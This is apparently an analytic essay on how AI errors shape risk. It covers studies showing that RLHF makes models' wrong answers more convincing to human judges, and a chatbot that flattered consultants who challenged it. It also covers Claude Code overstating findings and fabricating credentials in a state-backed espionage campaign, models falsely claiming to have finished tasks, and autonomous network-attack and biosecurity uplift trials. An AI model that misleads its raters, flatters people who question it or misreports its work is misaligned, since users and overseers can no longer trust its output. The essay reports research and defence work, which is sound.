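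The models also made mistakes on easy questions. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right, after allowing for lucky guesses on the multiple-choice ones. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Someone who has seen a model correctly add two 50-digit numbers has little reason to check its answer to 3913 + 92, and so may miss a mistake there.

Zhou and colleagues later collected examples of the same problems in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, so the collection shows that the failures persisted but not how common they were.

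The loss of non-answers wasn't inevitable, as Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate shows. Asking an easy question is also much safer than it was, judging by the best models' scores on *Humanity's First Exam*.

### Training on approval

Most chatbots are trained partly with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a chatbot's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, then adjusts the chatbot to get higher predicted ratings. If raters can't tell whether an answer is right, this process can reward answers that merely look right.

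Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to notice. They used RLHF to train small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge output from before and after the training. The 35 people who judged answers about passages had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes for each and could run tests. For the passages, the researchers tried two ways of predicting which answers people would approve of, one based on general preferences between chatbots' answers and one based on judgements of this task.

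People approved the trained models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but it was hardly more likely to be correct. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers. Its last column shows how much errors would have had to fall to offset people missing a larger share of them.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Cut in errors needed to break even |
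|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 33% |
| Passages, task judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% | 37% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 38% |

A change in which questions the model got wrong can't explain the rise, because Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Carelessness can't explain it either, because people used the full three minutes on the passages in both cases, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540), and wrote slightly more tests for them.

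Training changed the kinds of errors the model made. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, or invented evidence that had nothing to do with the question. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs became harder to read, so people had to rely more on their own tests, which were usually simple. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, yet it passed every test the human judge wrote. The training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which made this outcome fairly likely.

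A later re-examination casts serious doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll report that the original code cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model in training therefore usually had no way to find the right answer. The model that scored its answers by predicting approval didn't see the passage, so it couldn't recognise a right answer either.

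When Fluri and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%, and predicted approval now rose with it. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study, so they don't know whether people would have found the remaining wrong answers more convincing. They think that training on approval can reward models for misleading people, but that the original experiment probably exaggerates the effect.

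The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that many companies also have to shorten texts during training. They had withheld the passage from the scoring model on purpose, because people don't have time to check a long document for every answer. That fairly describes much everyday use, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer.

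Even if the whole increase in missed errors were real, the gain in accuracy that Fluri and colleagues found would more than offset it. If a model is wrong 51% of the time and people accept 46.7% of its wrong answers, they accept about 24 errors per 100 answers. If it is wrong 28% of the time and they accept 70.2% of its wrong answers, they accept about 20. This calculation is rough because it combines figures from different models, but it suggests that the danger lies mainly in questions where training can't make the model more accurate. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers instead of approval, it became more accurate and its errors misled people far less often, which is consistent with this.

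Evidence from chatbots in wider use is less direct. Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings* describes an analysis of 4,900 chatbot summaries of scientific abstracts. The summaries were five times as likely as those by human experts to generalise beyond what the research had found. Newer models were less accurate than older ones, and asking for accuracy made the problem worse. An exaggerated summary is hard to detect without reading the original, and most people use summaries so they don't have to do that. Selection would only increase the share of errors that are subtle, so it can't explain why newer models made more of them.

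Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries 'exaggerate findings', study warns* reports that the researchers suggest training may be partly responsible. Human raters may prefer a simple answer to a precise but complicated one, and a model trained to be helpful may become less inclined to express uncertainty. The researchers present this as speculation and didn't train any models to test it.

Someone who suspects an error may also fail to confirm it by asking the model, and may be persuaded to accept it. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged an AI model when they thought its answers were wrong. The more they objected, the more the model used persuasion techniques such as flattery, a pattern the researchers call "persuasion bombing".

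### How much fluency makes up for mistakes

Approval training changes both what a model claims and how it writes. Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands tried to separate the two in a 2026 experiment. Participants read chatbot conversations about *The Lord of the Rings*, in which the chatbot was either fluent or curt and either accurate or prone to hallucination. According to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, people rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

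People may still have noticed the mistakes. If fluency raises the ratings of accurate and inaccurate chatbots alike, a fluent, accurate chatbot would have scored higher than either of these two. The mistakes would then have lowered the fluent chatbot's rating by about as much as fluency raised it.

The participants also read conversations instead of having their own, so they couldn't ask a follow-up question or test an answer they doubted. They had nothing at stake in whether a claim about Tolkien's novel was true, and people might be more careful with medical advice. Above all, credibility ratings don't measure how often people notice errors. People can reject a claim from a chatbot they generally find credible, or overlook a mistake by one they distrust.

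A chatbot's manner can also make its errors harder or easier to catch. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports on an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more its users set aside their usual doubts about machines, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". People don't always catch obvious errors, then, and the 90% catch rate in the earlier example may be too high. But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, concluded from an experiment with a difficult quiz that a polite chatbot made people less susceptible to its errors.

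### When the change does more harm than good

An update that improves only a model's style removes no errors, so if it raises the miss rate, it increases harm. If the increases that Wen and colleagues measured were typical, an update that also removes errors would have to remove between a third and two fifths of them to keep harm from rising, assuming that each missed error does the same harm as before.

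As with falling vigilance, the number of missed errors could grow most, proportionally, among careful checkers. If people accept 10% of wrong answers, perfectly convincing errors could raise the number they miss tenfold, but if they already accept 70%, the number could rise by only about 43%.

Harm is most likely to rise on questions where a developer has plenty of ratings but no reliable way to find the right answer. In arithmetic or programming, a developer can reward a model for being correct and check whether it makes fewer errors. For business advice or a summary of a long report, the developer may have only the opinion of someone who hasn't seen how the advice turned out or read the report. Higher ratings could then come from fewer errors or from more convincing ones, and the developer couldn't tell which from the ratings alone.

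## How errors break long tasks, and what that has meant for cyberattacks

When a criminal uses a model for a job with many steps, any one mistake may make the whole job fail, so even a low error rate may give a good deal of protection. That protection can disappear quickly, because a small gain in accuracy at each step greatly increases the chance that the whole job succeeds.

### The arithmetic of many steps

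Suppose a job has *n* steps, all of which have to work, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*. If success at one step doesn't affect the others, then

*chance of finishing = pⁿ*

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Someone who asks a single question will hardly notice the difference between a model that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 99.9%. In a 100-step task, the same improvement raises the chance of finishing from 37% to 90%. Another tenfold cut in errors would raise it only to 99%. Errors would therefore stop almost every 100-step attack by a model that is right 95% of the time at each step, but few attacks by one that is right 99.9% of the time.

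The formula also gives the length of job a model can manage. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an 80% chance of finishing a job of about 22 steps. At 99.9%, it makes a tenth as many errors and has the same chance of finishing a job about ten times as long, or about 223 steps.

### Who can correct the errors

Few people give up at the first mistake. If someone catches and fixes a share *r* of the errors, then

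*success rate per step = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)*

A novice who can't correct any errors has an *r* of zero. Suppose an expert corrects 80% of errors, and both attempt a 50-step job. The table shows their chances of finishing.

| | Model right 95% of the time per step | Model right 99% of the time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 8% | 61% |
| Expert | 61% | 90% |

With the better model, the novice has the same chance of success as the expert had with the worse one. The novice's chance grows almost eightfold, while the expert's grows by half. Unskilled users therefore gain the most when a developer removes errors.

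Correcting an error doesn't always take skill, though. A wrong password fails at once, and a faulty program often crashes. If a novice can see that a step has failed and have the model retry it once, with the same 95% chance of success, the chance of finishing all 50 steps rises from 8% to 88%. A mistake in a laboratory procedure may not show for days, so the model's errors are probably less of a barrier to computer crime than to crimes that need laboratory work.

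Retrying carries little risk only when nobody is monitoring the network, because repeated failures may otherwise alert the security team and end the attack.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The steps in a real task aren't equally hard. Suppose a task has 32 steps, and a model succeeds 99% of the time on each of 31 steps but only 10% of the time on the other. Its average success rate is about 96% per step. If every step had that rate, the model would have a 29% chance of finishing the task. Its actual chance is 7%, because the hard step stops 90% of the attempts that reach it.

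Errors can also cluster in particular jobs. A model that does half of its jobs perfectly and gets 2% of the steps wrong in the other half gets 99% of steps right on average. It finishes 57% of 100-step jobs, compared with the 37% given by the formula. An attacker may also have several routes to the same goal, in which case not every step has to work.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* lets us compare the formula with a real test. The institute built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If all steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of finishing would mean a success rate of about 96% per step, and the failed attempts would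 have completed about 12 steps on average. The seven failed attempts actually averaged about 18. The harder steps may have come late, although with ten attempts the difference could be chance.

A second simulation, Cooling Tower, ends with an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network that comes before the equipment and never finished the simulation, so the result can't show how well the model attacks industrial systems.

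### An espionage campaign with invented passwords

The best-known case of errors hindering attackers is the 2025 espionage campaign in which a model fabricated credentials. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

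Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main stages, at perhaps four to six decision points per target, according to Anthropic's announcement. In one example from the full report, the model worked for one to four hours, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

The model often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported obtaining credentials that turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check every result it reported carefully. In November 2025 Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

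The two kinds of error need different kinds of correction. Anyone can find out that a password is wrong by trying it, but only someone who knows something about the target can recognise that a supposedly secret document is public. A state-sponsored group presumably has such people, and if the example is typical, they needed only minutes to review hours of work. Less experienced criminals might have sifted through worthless files for days.

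It is less clear whether the errors protected anyone. Anthropic doesn't report how many credentials the model made up, or whether any target escaped as a result. Most of the 30 or so targets seem to have kept the attackers out, but good defences could explain that just as well. The case is fair evidence that errors slowed the attackers and kept people involved, but weak evidence that the errors prevented intrusions.

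Several security researchers doubted the whole account. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that much of the scepticism arose because Anthropic published no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own systems. Anthropic also didn't answer the site's requests for technical information. Security expert Kevin Beaumont thought the operational impact was probably zero, because the attackers relied on well-known tools that existing defences would detect. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement "marketing guff". The day after publishing, Anthropic corrected its claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. It had made thousands of requests, often several per second.

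These doubts most weaken the 80% to 90% figure, which nobody outside Anthropic can check and which makes its product look powerful. The reports of fabrications are easier to believe because they reflect badly on the product.

### Whether fabrication still gets in the way

Models have become much better at finishing simulated attacks since then. The AI Security Institute measures the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, counted in the hours an expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If a task that takes twice as long has twice as many steps of the same difficulty, the error rate per step was halving about every 4.7 months.

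For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from around the time of the espionage campaign, the length was 16 minutes. By May 2026 the institute could no longer measure it properly for the best models. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which would take an expert eight hours or more.

The table shows how often models finished the institute's simulated network attacks in 2026.

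| Simulation | Model | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is the hardest of the three. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two Astra models found ways in that the institute hadn't intended. GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its attempts, so its true success rate is probably at least 78%. With a lower rate, it would finish all 12 less than 5% of the time. Its fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50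 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The same article lists good reasons for caution. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

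Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, test a single stage of an attack. A model gets a list of known flaws in an old version of Firefox and must turn one into a working break-in, without the browser's outer layers of protection in place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported 245 successes in 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Claude Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5.

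Those 245 successes include repeated uses of the same flaws. When Mythos Preview took the test, almost every success relied on the same two. Results were more modest in a broader test, in which Anthropic pointed its models at roughly 830 places where outside data enters open-source programs and asked them to find a flaw and exploit it. All three newer models found at least a minor flaw about 80% of the time. Mythos 5.1 took full control of 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. The models differed much more at exploiting flaws fully than at finding them, as one would expect if small gains in reliability matter most in the longest jobs.

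The security company Irregular also found limits when it gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra never broke into a fully hardened target in those tests, and that neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

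These tests all record whether an attack worked, not how often the model made things up. A model that invents a password can still succeed if it notices the password fails and finds another way. Anthropic does report that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has finished a task. It also places the model in a category that still needs human input to complete large-scale operations, but doesn't name fabrication as the reason. By contrast, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it judged that the model, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

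Fabrication evidently no longer stops the best models from taking over a network that nobody is monitoring. It could still matter on a well-guarded network, where one mistake might alert the defenders. Criminals may also be using older or weaker models than those tested, or struggling with safeguards that the testers had switched off. For them, GTG-1002's experience may still be typical.

### Reports of flaws that didn't exist

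Fabrication has also hurt defenders. curl, a free program for transferring data, has perhaps thirty billion installations, according to *curl up 2026 summary* by its founder and lead developer (Stenberg, 2026). A few volunteers and employees maintain it, and for years the project paid people who reported security flaws. Language models then made it easy to write a convincing report without understanding the program.

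A talk by Stenberg (2026), *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, includes one such report. It named a function that doesn't exist and described a crash that never happened, with an invented debugging session as evidence. According to Stenberg in *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, by the time curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, fewer than one in twenty of the reports its maintainers had to read was useful.

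Invented software flaws burden defenders more than attackers. An attacker whose model invents a flaw loses some time testing it, while a maintainer has to deal with invented flaws reported by hundreds of strangers, who may not have tested anything. A model that fabricates less therefore clearly helps maintainers.

In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Stenberg mainly credits better tools, though ending the payments might also have put off careless reporters. Countless other projects had seen the same change, Stenberg told etn.se in *New problem*.

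Accurate reports then became the problem. In May 2026 curl was receiving four to five times as many reports as in 2024 (Stenberg, quoted in Willison, *The pressure*, 2026). During one stretch in October, about ten arrived each day (Stenberg, *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*, 2026). The maintainers responded by handling all but the most serious flaws in public, so that more people could help.

An accurate report also takes longer to deal with than an invented one. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist by searching the code for the function's name. Stenberg says that judging whether a real bug is dangerous takes hours or days. Suppose ten invented reports take half an hour each and ten accurate ones take an eight-hour day each. The accurate ones take 16 times as much work, but the project gets ten repairs from them.

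In November Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five of them. Another 36 were bugs with no real bearing on security, three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong, because the AI had recommended replacing safe code with a version that contained the flaw it was warning about. So 41 of the 45 reports described real problems, but only one in nine described a vulnerability. The most common error was now misjudging how serious a bug was, which is harder to spot than an invented function.

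### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

If models can find real flaws, defenders can fix them before attackers find them. Anthropic started Project Glasswing for this purpose in April 2026, and gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations before making models of that class more widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

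Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity, and by late May experts, mostly from outside security firms, had carefully checked 1,752 of them. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, a large change from the fabricated reports that curl had received a few months earlier. As with curl, the model was worse at judging severity, and the experts agreed that the flaw was high or critical in only 62.4% of the cases they checked.

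Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 1,596 disclosed findings, 97 of them with a confirmed patch. These figures somewhat understate the repairs, because the maintainers had had little time and some patch flaws without announcing it. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

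Companies that can repair their own code do better. In three weeks, business customers of Anthropic's security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a model available to anyone, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using several models to check its own cloud systems for configuration mistakes, and found and fixed several real ones.

A clean result from one model also doesn't mean that a program is safe. In May, Mythos found a single vulnerability in curl. The research that followed led to a release that fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most in curl's history, according to AISLE (2026), a company that sells a competing tool. Attackers can try several models, and they need only one flaw that the defenders' model missed.

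### Who gains more, and when

The formula for chained steps suggests that defenders can benefit from less reliable models than attackers can. A list of flaws is useful even if some entries are wrong, because each real flaw is worth fixing by itself, whereas an attack may need every step to work. If a model goes from 90% to 99% accuracy, a defender gets 10% more real flaws from a list of the same length, while an attacker's chance of completing 50 steps rises from 0.5% to 61%.

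At very low accuracy, defenders lose because they spend their time on flaws the model invented, as curl's maintainers did. At middling accuracy, defenders can gain a lot while long attacks still usually fail. At high accuracy, attackers catch up. This is only a rough guide, since some attacks need few steps and defenders also have long tasks, such as testing a patch and installing it on thousands of machines.

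How long defenders stay ahead depends partly on who has the best models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's safeguards. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that in the AI Security Institute's tests, such models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on narrow tasks and seven on simulated networks. The institute put the gap at six to ten months in 2025. If a seven-month gap applied to Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing's partners would have a head start from April until about November 2026, when anyone could run a model as good at attacking networks. The institute warns that its results don't show whether open models will match the most recent jumps in performance.

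Seven months is more than enough time to write a patch that takes two weeks, unless the maintainers are already overwhelmed, but it may be far too short for users to install it. A published patch can also help attackers by showing them where to look, and better models shorten the time they need to turn that knowledge into a break-in. Anthropic expects software to become much safer eventually but sees new risks in the meantime. It has a commercial interest in the prediction that software will become safer, though the slow pace of repairs supports its concern about the risks before then.

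Defenders can make a long attack likely to fail with even a small chance of stopping it at each step. If monitoring gives them a 2% chance of stopping an intruder at each of 50 steps, even a model that never makes a mistake will finish only 36% of its attacks. Better models can help a security team achieve that rate, and the monitoring remains in place when the attacker upgrades to a model that makes fewer errors.

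Large software companies have probably become safer on balance, because they have early access to strong models and staff to act on the results. Organisations that patch late and monitor little have probably become less safe, because they were relying on attackers' mistakes more than they knew. In April, Mythos Preview could already take over a small, weakly defended company network once someone had given it access to it. Companies with such networks are also the least likely to have anyone to install patches.

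## How errors limit help with biological weapons

A model's errors are probably a bigger obstacle to making a biological weapon than to breaking into a network, but nobody can ethically test this by helping volunteers make a weapon. Researchers have instead asked people to do laboratory work with harmless materials, write plans that nobody carries out, and answer difficult questions about biology.

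### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that resemble the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet. The others could also use the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that usually block dangerous questions about biology.

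Participants had to work out for themselves how to do each task and which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, but only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The gap is only one person, so it doesn't show that AI made anyone worse. The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit either. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. Far fewer finished in either group. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is much harder to reconcile with the gain of 15 percentage points that the forecasters expected.

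There were some signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 69% of people grew cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (80% compared with 63%). People with AI also got further in procedures they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

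Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). This is weaker evidence than the main result because they chose the analysis after so few people had finished. A modest gain on single tasks is compatible with almost no gain in finishing all three, because anyone who fails one fails overall.

METR, which evaluates AI models and helped run the trial, reports that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. It also warns that such trials may underestimate what models can do in the real world, because participants may be slow to learn how to use them. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the problem. The trial also covered only novices, so it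 didn't measure how much AI would help a trained biologist.

### Advice that novices couldn't check

The participants' conversations with the models help explain the result. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when people had to assemble pieces of DNA, the models often got the sequences wrong, along with the *reagents*, the substances that make the reaction work. People with AI sent in their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but the models' errors used up the time saved, so they were no quicker to request the right ones.

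Assembling DNA was also where the AI group lost its lead. It was ahead at every step of that task except the last.

The participants noticed that something was wrong. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. All participants had received four hours of training in using models, which covered how to deal with hallucinations. But general distrust is of limited use to novices, who may know that some of the advice is wrong without knowing which part.

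A later analysis for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND puts more weight on the models' mistakes. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. They concluded that a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only thing holding the novices back. In their comparison, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method, while a 2026 model gets both right. They also show that advice became more accurate over that period.

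If so, the errors that held back Active Site's novices may have partly disappeared within about a year. The same novices might still fail, because they would have to carry out the advice.

### Larger gains at a computer

AI helps novices far more with biology tasks done on a computer ("in silico") than with hands-on lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). For four of the eight sets, the researchers also had scores from experts who had worked without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of those four.

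The comparison with experts makes the novices look somewhat better than they were. Novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Five of the eight sets were also multiple choice, which is easier than coming up with an answer. The figure of 4.16 is also less certain than it looks, because only ten people did all the multiple-choice and written questions.

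The models often did better on their own than the novices did with their help. Some novices must therefore have rejected right answers, or asked for help in a way that produced worse ones. Someone who can't spot wrong answers will also have trouble recognising right ones. The novices would often have scored higher by copying the models' answers, but the same habit would have led them into mistakes when assembling DNA.

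This trial and Active Site's used models of the same generation, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't be the reason this trial found so much more uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. It also describes tests of earlier models that found little uplift even on written tasks. An OpenAI study with 100 participants found that GPT-4 improved accuracy slightly at most, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a model.

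### Errors or lack of practice

*Tacit knowledge*, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to convey in text, can't fully explain the gap between the computer and the laboratory, though people often cite it as the reason. Growing cells requires much of this knowledge, since a person has to keep everything sterile and judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the novices without AI managed to grow them, many more than Hong and colleagues had expected. The novices fell short of expectations mainly in assembling DNA and producing the virus.

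Model errors can't be the whole explanation either, because people in the internet group had no model to mislead them and finished just as rarely. The errors help explain why AI didn't make the work much easier, but not why it was hard to begin with.

It may be impossible to say what share of the failures each barrier caused. As an invented example, suppose a novice has a 25% chance of getting a correct plan and a 25% chance of carrying out a correct plan properly. The chance of success is then about 6%, close to what the trial found. A model that always gave a correct plan would raise it to 25%, as would perfect hands-on skill with the old model. Either change alone would leave three quarters of people failing, but the two together would remove every failure. Better advice can therefore multiply the chance of success several times over, even for people who lack practice.

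*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on would-be attackers' inexperience, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The argument is based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on a trial. Active Site's cell-growing results support it to some extent, but only 6% of participants finished the core tasks, which suggests that individually basic skills can be hard to combine. A real attempt would also be harder than the trial, which supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to join the tasks into one continuous procedure.

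### Eighteen ways for a plan to fail

Anthropic measures errors more directly, by counting the critical failures in written plans. It gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience 16 hours to write a complete plan for producing a virus that is difficult to make. The method is already public. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The models used in the test had no safety training that might have led them to refuse.

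| Who wrote the plans | Number of plans | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

People with Mythos Preview averaged more than 3.6 critical failures per plan. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8, or 10% of the possible total, notable. The two best plans, one written with Mythos Preview and one with Opus 4.6, each contained two critical failures, so every plan would have failed if someone had followed it as written.

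The averages don't show steady progress, since the people using Opus 4.6 made more mistakes than those using the older Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.6 group had three days to fit in their 16 hours, while the Opus 4.5 group had four, and with ten people in each group, a difference of one failure could easily be chance. The evidence that Mythos Preview helped is clearer, because the people using it did significantly better than six others who had only the internet.

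In the last row of the table, Mythos Preview made about as many critical failures alone as with a biologist. Five attempts are too few to be sure, but a doctorate in biology doesn't seem to have been enough to find the remaining mistakes. Finding them may require a specialist in that kind of virus.

### From fewer failures to a flawless plan

An average doesn't directly give the chance that a plan contains no critical failure at all. A rough estimate is possible if each of the 18 points is equally likely to go wrong and failures are independent. It then works like the formula for an attack with many steps:

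*chance of a flawless plan = (1 − average failures ÷ 18)¹⁸*

| Average critical failures | Chance of failure at each point | Chance of a flawless plan |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 (Opus 4.6) | 37% | 0.03% |
| 5.6 (Opus 4.5) | 31% | 0.1% |
| 4.3 (Mythos Preview) | 24% | 0.7% |
| 1.8 (Anthropic's benchmark) | 10% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 60% |

Cutting failures from 6.6 to 4.3 adds less than one flawless plan per 100. Cutting them from 4.3 to 1.8, a similar reduction, adds 14. Cutting them from 1.8 to 0.5, a smaller reduction, adds 45. Later gains in accuracy therefore add much more risk than early ones. A developer who saw two generations of models improve without producing a usable plan might wrongly expect the third to be equally harmless.

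The step from 6.6 to 4.3 multiplies the chance of a flawless plan by about 27, and the step from 4.3 to 1.8 multiplies it by about 20. The first step adds little in absolute terms because the chance starts near zero.

Real failures are unlikely to be independent, which can change the estimate a lot in either direction. Suppose half of a model's users average 1.8 failures per plan and the other half average 6.8. The overall average is still 4.3, but about 7.5% of plans are flawless instead of 0.7%, and nearly all of those come from the better half. An average can therefore hide the few people who are close to success and matter most for misuse.

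Suppose instead that everybody fails at the same four points. The average could again be 4.3 failures per plan, but no plan would be flawless until a model got those four points right, and then a large share of plans might become flawless at once. Anthropic's results are weak evidence for this pattern. If failures were independent, about four of the 12 plans written with Mythos Preview should have had three failures or fewer, but at most two did. With so few plans, the difference could be due to chance.

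If a user finds and fixes half of the failures in plans that average 4.3, the chance of a flawless plan also rises, from 0.7% to about 10%. The biologists had already had 16 hours to fix what they could, so further repairs would have to come from someone more expert, or from trying the plan to see where it fails. The trial didn't allow for such repairs. A determined group with a laboratory and plenty of time might learn a lot from its failures, although each attempt could take weeks and might attract attention.

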